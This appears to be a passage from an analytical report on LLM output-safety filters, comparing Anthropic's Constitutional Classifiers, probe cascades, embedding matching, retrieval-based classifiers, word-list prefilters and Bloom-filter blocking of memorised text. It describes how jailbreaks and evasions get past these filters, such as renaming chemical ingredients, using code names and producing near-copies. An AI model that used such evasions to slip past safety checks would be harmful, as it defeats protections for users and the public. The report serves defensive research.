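The prototype was resistant but impractical, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and built new classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. With rules on chemical weapons only, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules,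 the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

The chemical weapons version blocked 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. Together, these results don't show that a system that increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points withstood 3,000 hours of attack. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also mentions a bug bounty, presumably a later contest, in which somebody found a universal jailbreak.

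### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks on prompts and answers with a classifier that scores the two together. Attackers had, for example, persuaded models to call chemical ingredients "food flavorings", and an answer like that looks harmless without the prompt. The new classifier made the safeguards 50% more expensive to run, so the researchers looked for a cheaper way to screen most conversations.

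A linear probe is a classifier that uses activations, the internal numbers a language model calculates to generate each token of its answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a raw score. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

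The probe needed changes to the usual training method. One odd token can produce a very high score, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time. Each training conversation also has a single label, even though a harmful answer may begin with a harmless introduction. If two answers share an introduction and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the introduction's score towards 0.5. The researchers therefore made the penalty depend mainly on the tokens with the highest scores. The probe can then give the introduction a low score without a penalty, but it receives a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

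When the probe's score exceeds its threshold, a more expensive classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the conversation too. This happens in about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives a conversation a raw score of 1.2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.77, and the classifier gives it −2, which converts to 0.12. The combined raw score is 0.66 − 0.90 = −0.24, which converts to 0.44. With a final threshold of 0.5, the user would get the answer even though the probe flagged the conversation. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each one requires only some extra computing. The combination also catches more jailbreaks than either part alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

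*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Google researchers, describes a similar system that calls a larger model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their own version of the previous generation:

| System | Computing cost of the safeguards (previous generation = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
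|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Prompt and answer scored together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest result is that the final system needs much less extra computing. Anthropic reports that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

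Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on an earlier sample of traffic, with different rules. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, on which the researchers ran the final system in the background. The drop is about a third when measured from the previous generation's 0.073% in the table, and the final system refuses slightly more requests than the two intermediate designs.

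The evidence for better security is promising but thin. If the final system had been no more secure than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models and the contest rules changed along the way. Still, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

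### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns the mistakes in its training labels. da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained smaller classifiers to reproduce those labels. They chose Llama Guard 3 because it did best of several guard models tested against a separate set of labels, but its average score across the categories was only 0.517 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Much of what the smaller classifiers learned was therefore probably wrong according to the separate labels. The test used prompts, so accuracy on completions could be different.

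Some harms also have few examples to label. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged several rare categories, such as weapons and violent crime, to give the combined categories enough training data. They kept self-harm separate because it didn't fit with anything else, so it had little data. Anthropic's approach avoids the shortage by generating examples. A model writes each example to illustrate a rule, and that rule determines the label. The quality of the labels therefore depends on the rules and on the model.

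### The written policy

A large share of a classifier's apparent mistakes can come from the decision about what it should block. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared with the 0.05% above, because a session may include many requests and the rules for Fable 5 cover much more.

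Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably fine. The margin makes a partial jailbreak less serious, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier release and expected many of the flagged requests to be harmless.

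The biology rules were even broader and covered almost every question on the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed them in August. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now answer more questions about symptoms and lab results, but requests on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model.

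Before the change, a classifier that followed its policy perfectly could have blocked a student who asked a simple biology question. A false positive rate therefore depends on whether "harmless" means harmless in fact or allowed by the policy. Anthropic reports that the retrained classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be misused, but it gives no figure for recall. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive policy.

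Even a careful policy is hard to apply when the same text can serve good and bad purposes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An explanation of how the venom works might help a chemist or a poisoner. This is a problem for the argument that harm lies in what a text enables, because what it enables also depends on who reads it. Anthropic responds by letting approved biologists and security workers use versions of the model with fewer restrictions.

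Changing a classifier's policy takes more work than removing a document from an unsafe corpus. The biology update took several weeks. Retraining can also introduce new errors. In June, after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

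Customers had already been complaining about interruptions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). According to Axios, Anthropic's September changes would give some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Yet Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking. In November, Anthropic kept strong safeguards for both subjects, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

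### Tests that resemble real use

A classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score on many safety tests. The five public benchmarks that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used contain only harmful prompts, so the researchers set aside 600 harmless ones to measure false positives. They favoured harmless prompts that look harmful, since a classifier is most likely to get these wrong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also uses harmless text, with separate sets for short prompts and for conversations with several turns.

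Harmless examples don't solve the problem if they are too easy. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile, developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic based it on the agency's list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from nuclear energy, medicine and policy, and generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test it. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

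These figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, because every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of all prompts. But Anthropic itself describes nuclear conversations as rare in real use. The harmless part of the test was also fairly small. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in five chance of getting all 80 right. That error rate would be a serious problem in a service with millions of conversations.

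Real conversations were harder to classify. Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, and when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged some conversations about them. Another system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending suspicious prompts without knowing it was running. Anthropic judges that the classifier works well on real traffic but has not published its recall or false positive rate there. In this trial the classifier was monitoring for misuse, so a false alarm could go to a further check before anyone acted on it. A filter that must stop an answer as the user reads it leaves much less time to correct a mistake.

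## The case for using both

A filter can combine features of search and classification. It can match texts by meaning instead of wording, have a classifier use a library of labelled examples, or run a word search that takes little compute and send only the matches to a classifier. Engineers have built and tested all of these designs, but the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from caches, social media posts, prompts and training documents.

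### Matching by meaning

The list of numbers that represents a text's meaning in semantic matching is an embedding, and the model that produces it is an embedding model. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, drawn as arrows from the same point:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a forum post about poison gas has the embedding (3, 4) and a completion has (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Drawn as arrows, both embeddings have a length of 5, so the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25 and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

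A semantic filter blocks a completion when its embedding has a cosine similarity above a set threshold with that of any passage in the unsafe corpus. The operator can still identify the matching passage, and the filter can catch paraphrases that exact matching would miss. But as with a classifier, the decision depends on a trained model's score and a threshold that someone has to choose.

The similarity score also makes mistakes. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a program meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It raised an alarm when the cosine similarity between the two versions fell below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.96, and the program missed all 56 altered instructions. Reversing an instruction often takes one word, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every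 word, so a score that responds strongly to wording can get both wrong. An output filter with this weakness might block "never mix bleach and ammonia" because the corpus contains "mix bleach and ammonia".

Frias also tried nine embedding setups at five thresholds taken from existing software or vendors' advice. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, never exceeded 0.70, and the median was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The test had only 80 pairs of texts. Better results may be possible, because the best embedding models did much better at distinguishing reversals from paraphrases when both shared the same number of words with the original.

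Changing the threshold can't fix a score that ranks texts in the wrong order. If a harmful paraphrase scores 0.85 against the corpus and a harmless warning scores 0.93, every threshold that catches the paraphrase also blocks the warning. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes this argument for semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work in which the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily.

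Caches also show that a stricter threshold reduces errors but finds fewer matches. In one test on search queries, *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports that a threshold of 0.80 found a stored match for 85.6% of queries, with an error rate of 34.3%. At 0.99, the error rate fell to 1.37%, but only 10.9% of queries found a match. An error here means a wrong answer to a question rather than a wrong block, so the rates don't carry over to a safety filter, though the trade-off probably does.

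The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. Random pairs of queries have an average cosine similarity of about 0 in one model and between 0.69 and 0.76 in another, according to *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026). A threshold of 0.55 is usable in the first model but would match almost everything in the second. The operator therefore has to set the threshold again after changing the embedding model, preferably using labelled examples.

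Even then, the threshold may not suit new text. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a small classifier that combines three measures of how much a model's reply overlaps with the documents it was given. At the default threshold, the classifier flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. In nearly all of these, the user had asked for a quotation or for a template to be reused. Xiao then raised the threshold until the classifier flagged fewer than 2% of a separate set of legitimate replies. It still flagged 15 of 192 replies to new kinds of request, or about 8%. With the same procedure, it flagged 69 of 192 replies from a different model.

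Companies already sell combinations of this kind. Microsoft's *Custom categories* uses embedding search "with a lightweight classifier" to detect new kinds of harmful content. It is an alternative to Microsoft's blocklists, which find only exact matches.

### A classifier with a library of examples

An operator can also keep the classifier and let it look things up. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a system of this kind built at Meta. The second half of the name stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching relevant text and adding it to a language model's input. The system checks a prompt in four steps:

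1. An embedding model turns the prompt into an embedding.
2. A search finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones in a library.
3. The program puts these examples, with their labels and short explanations, in front of a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained as a classifier.
4. The probability that the model gives to the word "unsafe" becomes the score.

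The original library had 3,484 safe examples and 3,566 unsafe ones. With only that library, the system did badly on an unfamiliar set of prompts called I2P++, scoring 0.229 out of 1 for precision averaged across all levels of recall. The researchers then added 1,691 examples to the library without retraining the classifier, and the score rose to 0.791. They estimate that such an update takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

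Adding a fairly small number of examples can help a lot. On prompts disguised with typing errors, odd punctuation and similar changes, the average score rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with 212 new examples and to 0.677 with all 1,691.

These gains are probably larger than an operator could expect against a new danger, because the added examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts. In I2P++, the unsafe prompts came from one collection and the safe ones were photo captions from another, so the new examples may have helped partly by teaching the classifier to recognise the two styles of writing. All the tests used prompts, mostly written for image generators, and a one-line request for a picture is very different from a long completion about chemistry.

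The researchers also tested how closely the classifier follows its library by swapping all the "safe" and "unsafe" labels in it. The classifier then flagged 99.5% of the safe prompts it had originally passed, but passed only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts it had originally flagged. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training that Llama 3 had already received. An operator can therefore add a prohibition through the library far more easily than lift one. With exact matching, an operator can lift a mistaken block by removing the document that caused it.

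In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and remove the final classifier. Their system, CaseLaw, moderates posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. It finds the 16 stored cases most similar to a new post, and each case whose similarity reaches its own cosine threshold counts as one vote for its label. If none does, the post goes to a human reviewer, which would be impractical for a chatbot because the user is waiting for the answer.

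The researchers tested CaseLaw on hostility between men and women, a subject where the platform's rules are subtle and change. Moderators labelled 50,000 posts with one of four levels of risk, and a change of policy then altered the labels of 10,000. These are averages over the four levels:

| System | Precision and recall, old policy | Precision and recall, new policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% and 83.9% | 82.9% and 82.8% |
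| Class-RAG | 79.5% and 78.6% | 66.0% and 66.1% |
| Classifier without a library | 77.2% and 76.6% | 65.1% and 65.6% |

Class-RAG could also use an edited library, but its performance fell slightly more than the ordinary classifier's. The new policy depended on exemptions, so part of the reason may be that prohibitions are difficult to lift.

Lu and colleagues call their method "training-free", but only the update needs no training. Even then, people had to relabel about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases, if the changed labels were spread evenly. The system also depends on another model, trained on 100,000 annotated posts, which picks out the suspicious passages of each post and summarises its main claim before the embedding step. When the researchers embedded the raw posts instead, precision on unsafe posts fell from 87.7% to 67.4% and recall from 85.2% to 64.6%. Most of the benefit of matching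 by meaning therefore came from training a model to identify which parts of a text matter.

A library also covers only the examples people have put in it. *CARO* (2026) makes this criticism of Class-RAG, which can draw comparisons only from its database. The most similar examples are not always the best ones to show a model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave general-purpose models past decisions from the moderators of Bluesky, another social network. On randomly chosen posts, typical examples of each violation worked better than the other selections it tried, including the examples most similar to the post under review.

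### A word list, then a classifier

The staged design mainly saves money. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a language model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons. They had to check more than 400 million documents before training, and running even a small classifier on each would have been wasteful.

The researchers began with about 15,000 scientific papers on risky subjects, such as how viruses become more infectious. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers, then checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly" but also "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data. This cleared 91.6% of documents for the main stage of training and 90.6% for a shorter final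 stage. The rest could go to a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model. The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, the word list had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%. Together with the published accuracy of 54.7%, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 69%. The rate would be much lower on ordinary text, because many of the harmless documents in the test set were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged. Still, it shows why the researchers wanted a classifier to review the documents the list flagged.

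The classifier rejected a document if any part of it scored above a threshold of 0.0105. It removed about 5% of the documents for the final stage, while the list alone would have removed 9.4%. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have removed 2%.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data and tested what they knew:

| Filter used throughout training | Risky biology questions answered correctly | Average on general tests |
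|---|---:|---:|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the biology questions. Adding the classifier kept nearly all of the protection and seems to have harmed general knowledge less. However, each row describes a single model, and differences this small could be due to chance.

The classifier never checks text that the word list has cleared, which is the design's weak point. This mattered little here because the list missed only about 2% of the risky documents, and their writers weren't trying to avoid it. But a chatbot user can get around a word list by asking for code names in place of technical terms. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also run a check that takes little compute before one that takes more, but their first check is a trained probe rather than a word list.

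### Anthropic's comparison of filters

Combining filters can also work no better than using one of them alone. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared filters for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's training data.

Having no labelled documents, they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless documents, and a version without safety training answered weapons-related questions to produce harmful ones. The researchers measured each classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

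F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a set of rules, had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that the researchers had finetuned (trained further on labelled examples) scored 0.94. They also built a string match that measured how densely the names of particular dangerous things occurred in a document. They did not calculate its F1 score because they had designed it to find only some kinds of harm.

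The prompted classifier required too much compute to run on all the training data, so the researchers built three filters around the finetuned classifier and trained models on the filtered data. The first filter used the finetuned classifier alone, the second added the string match so that either could flag a document, and the third combined the two classifiers in two steps.

Adding the string match did not consistently improve the balance between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping ordinary science. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic suggest that the classifier already caught most of the documents containing the listed names. The two-step filter did worse than either alternative, although it included the classifier with the highest F1 score. Models trained on its output even did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

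The likely explanation is that real documents differ from the artificial ones in the F1 test. A model's direct answer to a weapons question is easier to recognise than a paragraph in a long web page. Harmful documents are also much rarer on the web than in the test. Suppose a classifier has precision and recall of 0.96 on a test where half the documents are harmful, so its false positive rate is 4%. If only one document in a thousand were harmful, its precision would fall to about 2%.

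Anthropic chose the finetuned classifier alone. At the selected threshold, filtering cut accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would give 25%), without a significant drop on the other tests.

This comparison is the closest available test of adding a text match to a harm classifier, but its results apply only partly to blocking completions. A list of names is much cruder than a search for long copied passages. The researchers also judged each filter by what a model knew after training rather than by how many harmful documents the filter missed. And wrongly removing a harmless document does little harm when millions of others can replace it, whereas wrongly blocking a completion leaves a user without an answer.

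The unit of text a filter judges also matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models but not biological knowledge. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens damaged biological knowledge less than removing whole documents, because useful documents often contain unwanted passages. A filter that sorts documents well may therefore be poor at finding the dangerous line in a completion. Their token classifier also used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term, whereas a filter that checks an answer as the model writes it can use only the words written so far.

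### Combining the error rates

An operator who runs a matching filter and a classifier together can block a completion when either one flags it or only when both do. Suppose the matching filter has a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.01, and the classifier has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.005. Suppose also that their results are independent among harmful completions and among harmless ones.

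If either filter can block a completion on its own, a harmful completion gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so recall is 0.95. A harmless completion gets through when neither filter flags it, with probability 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.985, so the false positive rate is about 0.015. If both filters must flag a completion to block it, recall is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the false positive rate is 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005.

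In the earlier invented test of 10,000 completions, 100 of them harmful, the expected results would be:

| Rule for blocking | Harmful completions blocked | Harmless completions blocked | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching filter only | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Classifier only | 90 | 50 | 65% |
| Either one flags it | 95 | 148 | 39% |
| Both flag it | 45 | 0.5 | 99% |

Adding the matching filter to the classifier catches five more harmful completions and blocks about 98 more harmless ones. The operator could also catch more by lowering the classifier's threshold. If that caught 97 harmful completions for the same number of false alarms, the matching filter would add nothing to safety, although its record of sources might still be useful. A fair test of a combined filter would compare it with the classifier alone at the same false positive rate.

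Blocking a completion only when both filters flag it gives a false positive rate of just 0.00005 if the filters' errors on harmless text are independent. If the matching filter also flagged every harmless completion that the classifier flagged, the rate would be 0.005, a hundred times higher. Some overlap is likely, because a long technical phrase that a chemistry lesson shares with a weapons manual can both trigger the matching filter and raise the classifier's score.

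The gain in recall is just as uncertain. If the matching filter caught only completions that the classifier also caught, blocking everything flagged by either filter would leave recall at the classifier's 0.9. Both filters can easily catch a recipe copied from a well-known manual, and both have difficulty with one in an unusual language that uses code names for the ingredients. Semantic matching probably overlaps with the classifier more than exact matching does, because semantic matching and the classifier both rely on a language model's representation of the text.

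However, filters that work in very different ways can have nearly independent misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. A set of text-pattern rules missed 13.4% of 560 dangerous actions, and a language model judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language models that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% of misses in common, compared with an expected 1.1%. This favours pairing a classifier with a text search over pairing it with another classifier, at least when nobody is trying to evade both. On a separately built set of actions that were harder for all the checks, the misses of the rules and judges were only about halfway to independence.

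Yang also found that improving one filter does not necessarily improve the combination. With extra rules for cloud services, the rule-based filter missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but at least one of the language models was already stopping each of the additional actions it caught.

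## Which misses more when the wording changes

Changes in wording are the most likely reason for one filter to catch a completion that the other misses. The same dangerous instructions might appear in a calm, technical tone, in a paraphrase not meant to evade the filter, or in a deliberate disguise. Researchers have studied all three, but almost always with one kind of filter at a time, so most comparisons between the two are indirect.

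### Dangerous text in a neutral tone

Das and colleagues expect an answer like their chloroform example to get past toxicity filters but not past TraceShield, though they don't test this. Their examples of the filters they criticise are Detoxify and G-Eval (a method of having GPT-4 grade text), neither of which is a harm classifier.

Toxicity classifiers can miss toxic opinions that contain no openly toxic words. For *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo to answer provocative remarks with such opinions. One answer defended child labour in the Industrial Revolution as a way to learn the value of hard work, and the Perspective classifier rated it 3% toxic. Three annotators labelled each answer, and the researchers calculated the share of toxic answers that each of five classifiers missed. For comparison, they ran the same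 classifiers on tweets containing openly offensive words.

| Classifier | Offensive tweets missed | Toxic GPT-3.5 answers missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 14% | 97% |
| OpenAI's moderation model of 2023 | 73% | 97% |
| Small model trained on machine-written hate speech | 14% | 75% |
| Small model trained on hostile chatbot conversations | 2% | 64% |
| General language model with a prompt | 6% | 58% |

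These classifiers are old, and the answers were offensive opinions, not instructions for causing harm. But a classifier that misses a veiled insult, even though it is meant to detect insults, is unlikely to catch politely worded instructions for making poison gas.

Later studies also found Perspective weak. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) left it out of a comparison of safeguards because its performance was "extremely poor". *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) tested it against Llama Guard 3 on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had published with labels for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Perspective caught 55% of the harmful texts and Llama Guard caught 81%. However, Perspective's precision was 82% and Llama Guard's was 56%, which implies that Perspective flagged about 5% of the harmless texts and Llama Guard about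 29%. Llama Guard may therefore have caught more harmful texts partly because its threshold was lower.

A dedicated harm classifier can do much better on completions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested one that scores a harmful request together with a model's answer. On 596 answers that people had labelled, it caught 97.4% of the harmful ones. Gao's figures imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. That rate would be far too high for a public chatbot, but every answer in the test responded to a harmful request and so was harder to judge than ordinary traffic. The answers came from a set made for validating this classifier. Gao did not sort them by tone, so the result is only indirect evidence about neutral phrasing.

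Scoring the response as well as the prompt makes a large difference. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) trained several classifiers on prompts paired with full responses, only 3.6% of which were harmful. The best classifier's precision, averaged across all levels of recall, was 0.885 when given both the prompt and the response, and 0.052 when given the prompt alone. Random scores would give about 0.036. A classifier trained only on prompts might have done better than 0.052, but the study did not train one.

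The prompt matters too when the answer uses innocent-sounding words for dangerous things, so Cunningham and colleagues adopted a joint check of the prompt and answer. They set the thresholds so that it and the older system each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, which makes comparing their rates of serious jailbreaks reasonably fair. The joint check had the lower rate, but with only two such jailbreaks, there is roughly a one in five chance of a result at least this good even if it was no better. The time attackers needed also gives some support to the joint check. Four jailbreaks got the older system to answer every target question, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one did so against the joint check, and it took 100 hours.

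Tone doesn't affect a matching filter, as Das and colleagues say, but the filter finds no match if the output describes the chloroform procedure in different words from the known text. Many of the answers in their test were presumably calm, since the prompts posed as fiction or scholarship, and TraceShield still missed about a third of the unsafe ones. Its advantage on neutral text is therefore over toxicity classifiers, with no evidence of one over harm classifiers.

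### Near-copies and the Bloom filter

Copied text often changes slightly even when no one is trying to hide the copying. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (Kassem, 2023) gives the example of a sentence with a woman's name, address and phone number. A model reproduces it with one street name changed, so a test that compares whole sentences finds no copy, although the phone number is still there. A filter that searches for runs of matching words might do better. Only the tenth of the sentence's 17 words changed, which leaves runs of nine and seven words, so a filter that requires seven matching words would catch the copy, but one that requires ten would miss it.

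In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found that a model barred from copying its training data can still leak it. To learn what would still get through if exact matching worked perfectly, they built a system that made it impossible for a model to write certain sequences from its training data.

The system had to check every token as the model generated it, so it needed a very fast lookup. It used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which phrases are in a collection. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a phrase, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns text into a fixed but random-looking position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a phrase, the program calculates its positions the same way and checks the bits there. The phrase is probably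 in the collection if they are all 1, and definitely isn't if any of them is 0.

A small filter might use a row of 16 bits, all starting at 0, and three hash functions. If "the cat sat" gives positions 3, 7 and 12, and "sat on the" gives 1, 7 and 14, storing both phrases sets bits 1, 3, 7, 12 and 14 to 1. If "dog sat on" gives 1, 9 and 14, the 0 at position 9 proves that the phrase is not in the collection. But if "on the sofa" gives 1, 3 and 12, the filter reports a match for a phrase that nobody stored. Five of the 16 bits are 1, so a new phrase has about a (5/16)³, or 3%, chance of such a false match. A longer row makes false matches rarer. The filter never misses a phrase that it contains.

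Ippolito and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public dataset. Their Bloom filter held every sequence of ten tokens that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 for all ten-token sequences. Unlike a suffix array, it could not show which document a match came from.

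Their method, called MemFree decoding, works like this:

1. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token.
2. The program joins a proposed token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting sequence in the Bloom filter.
3. If the filter reports a match, the program sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another.
4. The process repeats for the next token.

Earlier sequences have already passed the check, so the program needs to look up only the one ending in the new token.

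The researchers gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and compared the 50 tokens each model generated next with the original. MemFree, which bans exact copying, made copied continuations less similar to their sources and had little effect on text the model was not copying. But some continuations were still close copies, because the model could change one token in every ten and keep copying. It might add a spelling mistake, alter the punctuation or write "&" for "and". In 0.16% of tests, MemFree made the continuation noticeably closer to the original.

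A filter that blocks finished answers does not push the model towards a near-copy, so the most relevant result for it is the one for GPT-Neo without MemFree. Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as an approximate copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, where 1 means identical. In the worst case, they found twice as many memorised passages this way as when they counted only exact copies. They warn that the cut-off could both overcount and undercount what a person would call a copy.

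The researchers also tested a commercial filter in GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, that could block suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. When they changed the style of the request, Copilot produced well-known code with different variable names, and the filter did not block it. Copilot also produced near-copies when given only the opening of a widely repeated text, because it changed some capital letters or spacing without being asked.

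### How much copying is inexact

Newer measurements show the same pattern in larger models. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tokens of a text from their training data and examined the next 50. They counted a near-copy if at most five edits would turn it into the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token.

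Researchers first had OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, choose the most likely token at every step. It copied 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages exactly, and 1.62% when near-copies were included. Chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random, so the researchers also counted passages that the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of reproducing. This raised the rates to 1.42% for exact copies and at least 2.57% with near-copies included. The rates were close to zero for Wikipedia text published after the model's training, so the copies are unlikely to be coincidences.

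The gap can be much wider for a single passage. Given one opening from *The Great Gatsby*, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had a 14% chance of continuing it exactly and at least a 72% chance of producing an exact or near copy. A filter that looked only for the full 50 tokens would miss about four in five of these copies. Researchers could extract 4,324 passages from the book with the largest Llama 2 model, 1,606 of them only as near-copies. Many of the changes were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

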